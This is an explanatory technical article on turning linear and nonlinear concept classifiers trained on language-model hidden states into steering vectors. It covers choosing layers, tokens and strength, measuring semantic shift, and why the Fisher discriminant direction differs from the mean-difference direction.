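# Steering Vectors from Concept Classifiers and the Measurement of Semantic Shift

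## What are concept classifiers, steering vectors and semantic shift?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state as it runs, to change the text it produces. This doesn't change the model's weights (the parameters set by training), so the effect ends when they stop adding the vector. One way to get a steering vector is to train a concept classifier, a small function that takes the internal state and returns a score for whether a concept, such as positive sentiment, is present. The classifier learns a direction in the space of internal states, and researchers can try that direction as a steering vector. Semantic shift is the change that steering causes in the meaning of the output, including any unintended change.

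### Hidden states and next-token probabilities

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel et al., 2023) describes a transformer as a running sum, in which each layer computes something from a token's current vector and adds the result back to it. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately.

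The hidden state, written h, is the value of that running sum for one token after a given layer. A model has a separate hidden state for every token at every layer, so inspecting or altering one requires choosing a layer and a token. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, each hidden state holds 1,600 numbers.

After the last layer, the model computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model picks the next token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A change to a hidden state in a middle layer therefore passes through all the later layers and can alter the probability of every token that follows.

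### A linear classifier on hidden states

To build a concept classifier, researchers collect texts with and without the concept, run them through the model, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and label it 1 or 0. A linear classifier then computes the score

w·h + b,

where w·h means multiplying the matching entries of w and h and adding up the products, and b is a constant. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a score of −2 about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

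The weight vector w is the classifier direction. It is perpendicular to the flat boundary formed by the hidden states that score exactly zero. Adding αw to any hidden state raises its score by α times the squared length of w, which is the basic reason to expect that w might work as a steering vector. But only the higher classifier score is guaranteed, and experiments are needed to find out how the model's later layers process the altered hidden state.

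One common measure in this field is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If someone picks one text that has the concept and one that lacks it, both at random, AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives the first text the higher score. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the constant b does not affect it.

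KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, q, is from another, p. It is the sum over all outcomes of p times the logarithm of p/q. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For example, if a model gives "great" and "terrible" probabilities of 0.5 each before steering and 0.9 and 0.1 after, the KL divergence is about 0.51 nats, with p as the distribution before steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, average this quantity over neutral sentences to estimate how much a steering vector disturbs predictions unrelated to the concept.

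### Adding a vector

In its simplest form, steering replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The classifier direction w is one candidate for v. Another is the mean difference, written Δμ: the average hidden state with the concept minus the average without it. The two are generally different vectors, and the better detector need not be the better steering vector.

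Concept classifiers and steering vectors both inherit flaws from the examples used to build them. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds its steering vectors from mean differences, notes that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the concept. The vector may then encode those other differences too. Classifiers have the same problem, because any feature that correlates with the label in the examples helps predict it.

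### The sentiment case

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) filled a template for short movie reviews with either positive or negative words. They trained a logistic-regression classifier to tell the two groups apart from the hidden states at the adjectives. Its weights, scaled to length one, gave a sentiment direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

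First they used the direction as a detector. They scored tokens from a large collection of web pages and had GPT-4 label the ones with the most extreme scores as positive, negative or neutral. The classifier direction gave the right sign for 89% of these tokens. It also responded to context. In all 27 examples with negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the negated word's score flipped between the first and the tenth layer.

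In one of their interventions, they replaced only the part of the hidden state along the direction, using the value from a matching review with the opposite sentiment. With the classifier direction in the model Pythia-1.4b, this reversed the model's preference between a positive and a negative completion for 86.4% of the template reviews. A random direction reversed none. On real review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the figure was only 16.8%, so results from templates may not carry over to real text.

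Tigges and colleagues also steered GPT-2 small by adding increasingly negative multiples of a sentiment direction in its first layer. They used only one prompt, the opening of an enthusiastic review. The completions grew steadily more hostile, and by a coefficient of −17 they were extremely negative but not completely incoherent. Tigges and colleagues worried that the additions might push hidden states outside the range the model normally produces, but the smooth transition and the replacement tests still gave them some confidence.

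The label "sentiment" makes the direction's meaning seem more certain than it is. They found another direction for emotionally charged words in general, good or bad. Adding the sentiment direction to it gives something like "positive", and subtracting gives "negative", so one can describe the same geometry as one two-ended scale or as two separate concepts. They also suspected that the sentiment direction might split further into more specific kinds of sentiment. The models they studied gathered sentiment information at commas and other neutral tokens as well as at emotional words, so the choice of token matters for both the classifier and the intervention.

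### The linear representation hypothesis

One direction can both detect and change sentiment only if the model's representation of sentiment is close to linear. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it the basis for steering vectors. The hypothesis grew out of work on word embeddings, the vectors that earlier systems assigned to whole words, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equaled "man" minus "woman".

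The linear representation hypothesis remains a hypothesis, and a loosely worded one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, on which all features are linear, from a weak version, on which some are. There are already counterexamples to the strong version, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a nonlinear feature is not one of those the hypothesis covers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses.

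Lee and colleagues propose testing the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset at a time. How the feature is defined matters. Linear classifiers on a model trained on records of the board game Othello told black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when they classified pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent.

The same survey distinguishes two claims that the literature often conflates. The first is that a linear classifier can recover the feature from the hidden state. The second is that the model uses this representation to produce its output. A high AUROC supports only the first, because evidence for the second has to come from an intervention. A theoretical result connects the two claims, but its proof covers only the last layer, while most successful steering happens in the middle layers.

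Steering also depends on the angles between the directions of different concepts. If the directions were all perpendicular, moving along one would not change the scores for the others, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that they are rarely exactly perpendicular. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering can still work with approximately linear structure, provided that this structure is common and stable enough. That seems the right standard, though it means that each new concept needs its own test.

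### A short history

The classifiers came first and were used for measurement. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier, or "probe", on the features at each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and kept them from influencing the network. Their labels were the image classes the network was learning to predict, although they noted that other labels would work too.

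Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user choose the concept. To study stripes, the user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier that uses the network's activations to tell the two sets apart. Kim and colleagues called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. They then calculated how fast the network's "zebra" score would change if the activations moved slightly along this vector. This is a derivative, so it can be computed without moving the activations, whereas steering moves them a long way along the vector. Because any random set of pictures also yields a vector, they retrained the classifier with many random comparison sets and kept only concepts that gave consistent results.

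Researchers working on text generation were also learning to control a model's output through its activations. In 2017 researchers found a single "sentiment neuron" in a language model and changed the tone of its text by fixing that neuron's value. A few years later, the Plug-and-Play Language Model used a separate classifier to adjust activations during generation, which required repeated gradient computations. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues removed the need for gradients in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference to the model's activations as it responded to a new prompt.

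Li and colleagues combined probes and steering in the same year. They trained a linear probe on every attention head to distinguish true from false answers, selected the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted those heads' outputs in a "truthful" direction at each generated token. They tried both the probe's weights and the mean difference as that direction. They were motivated by their finding that probes on LLaMA-7B identified correct answers far more often than the model gave them.

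By then there were many methods, but they had rarely been compared fairly. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores methods on both detection and steering, with 500 concepts for each model layer tested. For steering, an LLM judge (a language model that scores outputs against a written rubric) rates how well the response includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. Ordinary prompting steered better than every vector method tested, which made it a baseline for later methods.

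### Semantic shift

Semantic shift here means the change that steering causes in the meaning of a model's output. Researchers observe it by comparing the model's outputs on the same prompts with and without the steering vector. Target shift is the change in the concept they set out to change, and off-target shift is every other change in content, quality or behaviour.

Suppose an unsteered model praises a film's acting and pacing. A steered review that criticizes the same acting and pacing shows target shift and little else. A steered review might instead complain about a hotel, or repeat "awful" to the end of the page. A sentiment classifier could count all three as successes. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found this problem when it tried to change grammatical tense and aspect. The side effects ranged from slight alterations to a complete change of topic, and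 the paper's four main metrics did not detect them.

The border between the two parts is partly a choice. A negative review has to use some different words from a positive one, and it will probably mention faults the positive one left out. Someone has to decide which of these differences belong to "negative sentiment" before measuring the rest as off-target.

Semantic shift has no single standard metric. Turner and colleagues measured the target with a separate sentiment classifier, and the rest with one measure of fluency and one of relevance to the prompt. *FishBack* (2026) compares steering methods by their off-target KL divergence once each has changed the concept by the same amount. BERTScore compares two texts using the vectors that a language model assigns to their tokens. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), it had a correlation of 0.67 with the ratings of a judge who did not know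 which response was steered. That makes it useful, but the correlation is too weak to rely on BERTScore alone. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) instead uses "semantic shift" to mean the change in a text's sentence embedding (one vector for a whole passage) between drafts, with no steering involved.

The term "semantic shift" is older in historical linguistics, where it means a change in a word's meaning over time. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Old English *mete*, "food", which narrowed into *meat*. *Analyzing Continuous Semantic Shifts with Diachronic Word Similarity Matrices* (2025) gives the example of *horn*, which came to mean a brass instrument as well as part of an animal. The two uses of the term are easy to confuse because these linguists also work with vectors and measure how far they move.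 But they compare a word's use in texts from different periods, whereas research on steering compares outputs of one model on the same prompt.

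## How is a trained classifier turned into a steering vector?

To steer with a classifier direction w, researchers must choose the texts, the layer, the token, the scale and where to apply the vector. A poor choice for any of these can make a concept look impossible to steer.

### Texts, layers and tokens

The procedure starts with texts labelled by whether they contain the concept. For AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues used 144 training examples per concept, half of them positive. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by working the concept into its answers to instructions. The negative examples were ordinary answers from the model they planned to steer. This takes little work, but the two groups differ in author as well as in concept, so a classifier may pick up on both differences.

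Other researchers have used existing text. In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) scored 30,000 online comments with an existing toxicity classifier. Another option is to change only the prompt. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) asked the model what it thought of each of 400 general statements. They began half of the prompts with an instruction, such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage.

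The next step is to choose which layers to steer, usually by training one classifier per layer and comparing their accuracy on texts kept out of training. Cheng and Amo Alonso did this on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy reached about 90% for toxicity and 80% for sentiment, and it seemed to level off around layer 8, so they steered every layer after that. This method finds the layers where a classifier can detect the concept, which may not be the best layers for changing it.

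The choice of token matters at least as much. Many researchers use the hidden state of the last token, because in these models each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole text. Wu and colleagues instead trained on every token and gave each one the label of its text, so the word "the" in a passage about bridges counts as a positive example of bridges.

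Davarmanesh and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They tried to steer Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, toward 512 concepts in five groups: fears, love of particular places, personas, areas of expertise and moods. They kept the data and training method fixed and varied only which of four tokens at the end of the prompt supplied the hidden states. All four tokens belong to the chat format and are the same in every prompt, yet the average success rate ranged from 26.6% to 61.3% depending on the token used.

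No single token was best for every type of concept. For fears, the marker that opens the header of the assistant's turn gave 74.5%, and the marker that closes the header gave only 10.3%. For moods, the opening marker gave 72.5% and the closing one 99.0%. Davarmanesh and colleagues then chose the token separately at each layer, using the one with the most attention to the added instruction, which raised the average to 78.2%. After two more changes, to the labels and to the selection of layers, they steered about 95% of the concepts. Their classifier was nonlinear, but they saw a similar trend with linear and logistic regression. Because results vary so much with token position, a failed attempt at one position is weak evidence that a concept can't be steered.

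### Training and checking the classifier

Logistic regression finds the weights that minimize

−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Here n is the number of examples, y is an example's label (1 or 0), p is the probability the classifier gives to label 1, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The first term penalizes wrong or uncertain predictions. The second term, called L2 regularization, penalizes long weight vectors, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

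The penalty is necessary because hidden states have so many dimensions. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained each classifier in *Beyond Single Concept Vector* on 2,000 texts, while a hidden state of Llama-2-7B, one of their models, holds 4,096 numbers. With more dimensions than examples, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without the penalty, the weights would then grow without limit during training, because larger weights push the probabilities closer to 0 and 1. Perfect accuracy on the training texts is therefore no evidence that the classifier has found the concept.

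The classifier should therefore be tested on held-out data. Li and colleagues trained on four fifths of their data and tested on the remaining fifth, as did Cheng and Amo Alonso. Paraphrases of one text should all go on the same side of the split, or memorizing the training texts will raise the classifier's test score.

When the held-out set is used to choose the layer, the winning layer's score on that set tends to be too high, because it is the best of many noisy scores. The reported score should come from data that played no part in any choice. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) scanned 32 layers for a classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is correct. The winning layer had an AUROC of 0.716 on the held-out split but only 0.610 on a separate test set. The paper attributes most of the gap to a different temperature (the setting for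 how randomly the model picks tokens), so selection can explain only part of it.

### The trap in standardized inputs

Many people standardize the features before training a classifier. They subtract each feature's mean m and divide by its standard deviation s, so that all features have the same spread. The classifier then learns weights for the standardized features, so its weights are not a direction in the model's own hidden-state space.

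Suppose two features have s = (1, 10) and training gives the weights w = (1, 1). Two sensible ways to translate these weights give different results.

A classifier's weight vector w, trained on standardized features (h − m)/s, can be converted to raw hidden-state coordinates in two ways. Suppose w = (1, 1) and s = (1, 10). The first way is to rewrite the same classifier for raw hidden states, which divides each weight by the matching entry of s and gives w/s = (1, 0.1). The second is to take a step along w in the standardized space and compute the corresponding change in the raw hidden state. One standardized unit of the second feature equals ten raw units, so the raw step is s⊙w = (1, 10), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

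The cosine similarity between (1, 0.1) and (1, 10) is about 0.2, an angle of nearly 79 degrees. Both directions raise the classifier's score, but a raw step of length one raises it by about 1.0 along (1, 0.1) and by only 0.2 along (1, 10). However, (1, 10) moves each feature by one standard deviation, whereas (1, 0.1) moves the second feature by only a hundredth of one, so nearly all of the increase in score comes from the first.

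Both interventions are valid, but they differ, so a paper that standardizes its inputs should state which one it used. Adding the stored weights (1, 1) directly to the raw hidden states is a mistake because it matches neither intervention. The error can go unnoticed because that vector still raises the score. Standardizing also treats each feature separately and ignores how the features vary together, which the within-class covariance describes.

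### Sign and length

If label 1 means that the concept is present, w points toward the concept, and swapping the labels produces a vector that steers the wrong way. Some other methods, such as principal component analysis (PCA), don't determine a sign. PCA finds the line along which the data vary most, and v and −v describe that line equally well. EasySteer, a software package by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), chooses the sign for PCA by projecting the examples onto v and reversing v if the positive examples have the lower average. The same check works for a classifier direction and takes almost no compute. It's also worth steering a few prompts both ways to see the effect on the output.

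Wu et al. and Zhao et al. then scale w to length one, so that the steering strength α alone sets how far the hidden state moves. The original length of w depends largely on λ and on how cleanly the examples separate, so it is a poor guide to how far the state should move.

### Choosing the strength

The simplest rule is to use a fixed multiplier, α, which researchers choose by trying a few values, reading the outputs and keeping the one that looks best. But the chosen value doesn't carry over well to other layers, because hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer as the running sum grows. With a unit vector, α = 5 is a tenth of the length of a hidden state of length 50 and a fiftieth of one of length 250.

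A fixed multiplier can also overshoot. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered models along an average of several classifier directions to make them follow one instruction over a conflicting one. In an example about verb tense with α = +5, steering introduced a pattern of negation that was not part of the instruction. The paper describes this as a correlated side effect of pushing the hidden state so far along the direction.

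One remedy is to set the strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) scales its vectors to 3% of the average hidden-state length at each layer, then multiplies them by ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5 or ±2, so the push is between 1.5% and 6% of that average. This makes strengths comparable across layers but not across directions, because hidden states may vary widely along one direction and hardly at all along another. A 3% push would be routine in the first case and extreme in the second.

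Wu and colleagues instead set the strength by multiplying a steering factor by the largest score that the direction produced on the detection dataset, so the factor measures strength relative to the strongest natural example. For each concept, they generated responses with 14 factors, chose the best factor on five instructions and evaluated it on five others. Like the held-out check on the classifier, this split tests the result on data that was not used to select it.

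As the factor grew, responses followed the instruction less and less well for every method. The concept's presence rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising at the later layers.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer a theory that fits this pattern. They proved that in a simplified transformer steered with a mean difference, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as α increases. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones, so over a range of strengths, related tokens are still becoming more likely while unrelated ones are already becoming less likely. At higher strengths, the model's predictions collapse onto a few tokens. The theory unrealistically assumes that every concept is a separate set of tokens, but experiments on eleven language models supported its predictions.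 The peak's position depends on the prompt, so any single α will be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

### Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues set the steering strength according to the spread of the data along the direction. Their method changes the outputs of attention heads before the model adds them to the running sum. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so there are 1,024 places to intervene, and the method uses the classifiers to narrow these down.

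The true and false answers came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Li and colleagues ran each question and answer through the model and saved every head's output at the last token. They ranked the heads by how accurate each head's classifier was on the held-out fifth of the data and kept the top K.

For each chosen head they took a unit vector θ in the "truthful" direction and calculated σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ. As the model generated each token, they added

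ασθ

to the head's output. In their main setting K was 48 and α was 15. The factor σ adapts the push to each head, so that a head whose outputs vary little along θ gets a small push. An α of 15 is still a very large step, because it moves the output by 15 standard deviations, which is outside the range of practically all the examples the classifier learned from.

When θ comes from the classifier's weights, the intervention is equivalent to one step of gradient ascent on the probability that the classifier assigns to "truthful". But Li and colleagues used the mean difference as θ for their main results, including the rise in truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. For these results, they used the classifiers only to choose where to steer. People often cite this method as proof that a classifier's weights can steer a model, but the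 main results do not show this.

The push also does not depend on the model's current state, so a head whose output is already far on the truthful side gets the same addition as one on the false side.

### The smallest push that reaches a chosen probability

A classifier can supply the strength as well as the direction, because it gives a score for every hidden state. Suppose the goal is to raise the classifier's probability to some value p*. The score has to reach logit p*, which is the natural logarithm of p*/(1 − p*). The current score is w·h + b. After adding a push δ, the score becomes w·h + b + w·δ, so the push must satisfy

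w·δ = logit p* − b − w·h.

Many pushes do this. To find the shortest, split δ into a part along w and a part perpendicular to w. The perpendicular part adds length but leaves the score unchanged, because its product with w is zero. The shortest push therefore has no perpendicular part and is a multiple of w. Solving for the multiple gives

δ = (logit p* − b − w·h) w/‖w‖².

Its length is the missing score divided by ‖w‖. If the probability is already at p* or above, the right push is zero.

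For example, suppose the current score is −2, the length of w is 0.5 and p* is 0.9. The logit of 0.9 is about 2.2, so the score has to rise by about 4.2, which takes a push of length 4.2/0.5, or about 8.4. The first 4 units bring the hidden state to the classifier's boundary, where the probability is 0.5, and the other 4.4 raise the probability to 0.9.

The second part of that distance is less trustworthy than the first. If a weaker penalty had produced a classifier with the same boundary but weights twice as long, the boundary would still be 4 units away, but reaching 0.9 would take only 2.2 more units, for a total of 6.2. The "smallest push" therefore depends on λ unless the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the examples it scores at 0.9 really have the concept. The push also depends on the coordinates, because the formula finds the shortest push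 in the classifier's input space. With standardized inputs, it leads to the direction s⊙w from the two-feature example.

Cheng and Amo Alonso built LiSeCo on this calculation, though their formula has no constant b. The user sets an allowed range for the classifier's output, such as a toxicity probability below 0.005. At every steered layer, the method scores the hidden state of the token being generated. If the score is outside the range, the method moves the hidden state to the nearest point inside it, and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. Finding the smallest total push across all layers would require working out how each layer transforms the earlier pushes, so Cheng and Amo Alonso minimize the push at each layer separately.

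This guarantees only the classifier's score. In tests, the scores always landed in the chosen range, but the effect on the text was less exact. Stricter settings led to fewer toxic or negative continuations, but even the most extreme settings did not remove them all. Switching the output from English to Spanish worked almost completely.

The method also works best on text similar to the classifier's training data. For the Spanish task, Cheng and Amo Alonso trained the classifier on sentences from news, travel guides and books, then tested it on other kinds of prompts. With Gemma-2-2B, a separate language classifier put the average probability that the output was Spanish at 0.91 on text like the training data, 0.61 on parliamentary proceedings and 0.29 on computer code. Gemma often switched to another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese. Llama-3-8B did much better, scoring 0.89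 on code.

*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou et al., 2025) also replaces the fixed strength with a calibrated one. Its method, MERA, aims to reduce a model's errors on a task. MERA optimizes the direction, then calibrates when to steer and by how much, and does not steer when no confident correction is possible. This is an advantage over a fixed multiplier, which changes every output, including those that were already fine.

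### Where the vector goes in

The last choice is which tokens and layers to add the vector to, and practice varies a lot. Zhao and colleagues changed only the last token's hidden state, at every layer except the first and last. Others add the vector to every token, including prompt tokens, at every layer. EasySteer lets users restrict steering to particular layers, positions or tokens, or to one stage, such as processing the prompt or generating the answer.

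The choice of layers and tokens changes what α means. Because a transformer keeps a running sum, a vector added at 30 layers enters that sum 30 times, and the layers also respond to it. A strength of 1 at 30 layers may therefore intervene far more strongly than a strength of 10 at a single layer, so a reported α is of little use without the list of layers and tokens.

Cheng and Amo Alonso noticed that steering worked less well when the prompt already showed the unwanted attribute. For example, when they steered toward Spanish after an English prompt, the model sometimes took several tokens to switch. A likely reason is that the model still attends to the prompt's hidden states, which are not steered.

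The computation required is rarely the deciding factor. When Xu and colleagues added vectors at all 28 layers of a small model processing many requests at once, it generated 12.3% fewer tokens per second for short outputs and 6.5% fewer for long ones.

### Directions from nonlinear classifiers

A nonlinear classifier, such as a small neural network, has no single weight vector to copy, but it has a gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each entry of the hidden state changes. A tiny step along the gradient raises the score more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

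A linear classifier's gradient points along its weight vector w at every hidden state. A nonlinear classifier's gradient changes from one hidden state to the next, so researchers have to recompute it for each token and often take several small steps, as in the Plug-and-Play Language Model.

Averaging the gradients over many examples gives a fixed vector, but the gradients can cancel out. Suppose the classifier's score is the square of the hidden state's first feature. The gradient along that feature is 6 where the feature is 3, and −6 where it is −3. These two gradients average to zero, even though the score depends only on that feature.

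Recursive feature machines avoid the cancellation. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used them for both detection and steering. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Fit a classifier that scores a new hidden state by comparing it with all the training examples, where nearby examples count more. The distance between hidden states x and z is √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)), where M is a matrix that sets how much each direction counts. At the start M is the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.
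2. Compute the classifier's gradient g at every training example and average the matrices ggᵀ. The result, called the average gradient outer product, becomes the new M.

Each round makes distance count for more along the directions that affect the classifier's score and less along the others. After the last round, the top eigenvector of M is the direction along which the classifier's squared slope is largest on average. In the example with the squared feature, slopes of 6 and −6 both contribute 36, so they don't cancel and the method finds the first feature.

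Squaring also removes the sign, so the sign of this direction has to be checked, as with PCA. In the squared-feature example, neither sign is right for every hidden state, because adding to the feature raises the score at 3 and lowers it at −3. The method can find a nonlinear concept, but steering still moves the hidden state along a straight line, so it works only if the concept mostly increases in one direction along that line.

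Beaglehole and colleagues took one such vector for each layer and added it to every token at that layer. With as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept, they steered models toward other human languages, programming languages, particular senses of ambiguous words, Shakespearean English and invented facts. They found that earlier contrastive methods failed on some of these concepts. They also added two vectors together, for example to get dishonest answers in verse.

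Davarmanesh and colleagues later found that recursive feature machines steered 49.3% of the 512 concepts when using the fixed token position from earlier work. Better choices of tokens, labels and layers raised this to about 95%, so a large part of the final performance comes from the procedure around the classifier.

The nonlinear classifiers were not always better detectors. Beaglehole and colleagues tested them on HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting made-up content, using hidden states from the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On question answering, logistic regression was 92.8% accurate and the recursive feature machine 91.6%. When they transferred the learned directions to a more general set of responses, logistic regression fell to 71.0% and the recursive feature machine to 82.0%. The logistic direction seems to have relied more on features specific to the first dataset, and held-out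 accuracy on that dataset could not show this.

### How much the direction varies

A steering vector from a classifier is an estimate that varies with the sample of training texts. Zhao and colleagues measured this variation for 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town". GPT-4o wrote 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions for each concept. The researchers trained a logistic regression on 1,000 of each kind, drawn at random, and repeated the sampling and training 1,000 times per concept.

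The cosine similarity between the resulting directions was roughly 0.8 to 0.9 and generally higher in deeper layers. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, so a push of length 10 along one direction moves the hidden state 8 units along the other and 6 units at right angles to it. If the two classifiers detect the concept about equally well, much of that sideways movement is probably unrelated to the concept and may cause off-target shift. The true variation is probably larger, because all the samples came from the same pool of GPT-4o descriptions and texts from another source would differ more.

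Zhao and colleagues kept λ at 1.0 throughout, so their figures don't show the effect of regularization, but the two extremes can be derived mathematically. When λ is very large, the weights are close to zero and every predicted probability is close to 0.5. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the solution is then approximately Δμ/(4λ), so the classifier direction is nearly the same as that of the mean difference. When λ is close to zero and the examples are separable, the direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups, which depends on the few examples nearest to it. Moving λ from one extreme to the other can rotate the vector substantially with little change in accuracy.

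Averaging many classifier directions should remove some of the noise. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking Llama-2-7B for angry movie reviews and steering it toward joyful ones, with GPT-4o as the judge. At its best steering strength, the averaged direction scored 2.98 for joyfulness. A single classifier trained on all the examples scored 3.02, so averaging did not make the reviews more joyful. The averaged direction did better on a score for repetitive or chaotic text (4.9 against 5.9, where lower is better), but these scores varied erratically from one strength to the next, so the difference may be noise.

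## Why can the direction that detects a concept differ from the direction that changes it?

A classifier direction w is a rule for scoring hidden states, whereas a steering vector is a step from one hidden state to another. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, so one can easily be used as the other, but they respond differently to a change of units. If someone multiplies one feature of every hidden state by 1,000, any step along that feature also grows 1,000-fold, but the classifier's weight on it must shrink 1,000-fold to give the same scores. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, describe adding classifier weights to a hidden state as a "type mismatch" and propose adding them in a different coordinate system.

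### The direction that separates the classes best

Along a direction w, the average scores of the two classes differ by w·Δμ, and the variance of the scores within a class is wᵀΣ_W w. Detection works well when the gap is large compared with the spread, so the best detector maximizes

(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w).

Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

Σ_W w = [(wᵀΣ_W w)/(w·Δμ)] Δμ.

The bracket is a single number, so it affects only the length of w. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Σ_W leaves

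w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹Δμ,

where ∝ means "equal up to scale". This direction is the Fisher discriminant. If each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and both have the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap divided by the standard deviation within a class and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

The Fisher discriminant points along Δμ only if multiplying Δμ by Σ_W leaves its direction unchanged. This happens, for example, when all features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

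### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose a hidden state has two features, A and B, with

Δμ = (1, 0) and Σ_W = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

The classes differ by one unit in A and not at all in B, so B alone gives an AUROC of 0.5. But A and B rise and fall together within each class, so the Fisher discriminant, w ∝ (1, −0.8), puts a large negative weight on B.

This weight is useful because B shows how much of A's value is noise. Subtracting 0.8 times B from A keeps the gap between the classes at 1 but cuts the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to 0.6. The AUROC rises from about 0.76 along Δμ to about 0.88 along w.

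Steering along w lowers B by 0.8 units for every unit it adds to A. For example, both features might rise with the informality of a text, while A also rises with positive sentiment. The classifier subtracts B so that informality distorts its estimate of sentiment less, but adding w to the hidden state lowers B itself, which may make the text more formal. Steering along Δμ would leave B unchanged.

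Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the same problem for brain recordings. In one example, one channel records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so both get equally large weights, and someone who read the weights as a map would look for the signal in a channel that doesn't contain it. In another example, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. They warned that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut the wrong tissue.

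The classifier's weights, w, are a filter that extracts the signal, while the activation pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each feature. For a single score, the pattern is proportional to Σ_h w, where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of the hidden states pooled across both classes. Each entry of Σ_h w is the covariance between one feature and the classifier's score.

For the Fisher discriminant, the pattern is the mean difference. If π is the share of examples with the concept, the pooled covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the distance between the class means:

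Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ.

Multiplying this by w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ gives

Σ_h w = [1 + π(1 − π) ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ] Δμ.

The bracket is again a number, so Σ_h w ∝ Δμ. In the example with equal classes, Σ_h is [[1.25, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], and multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (0.61, 0), which has no weight on B.

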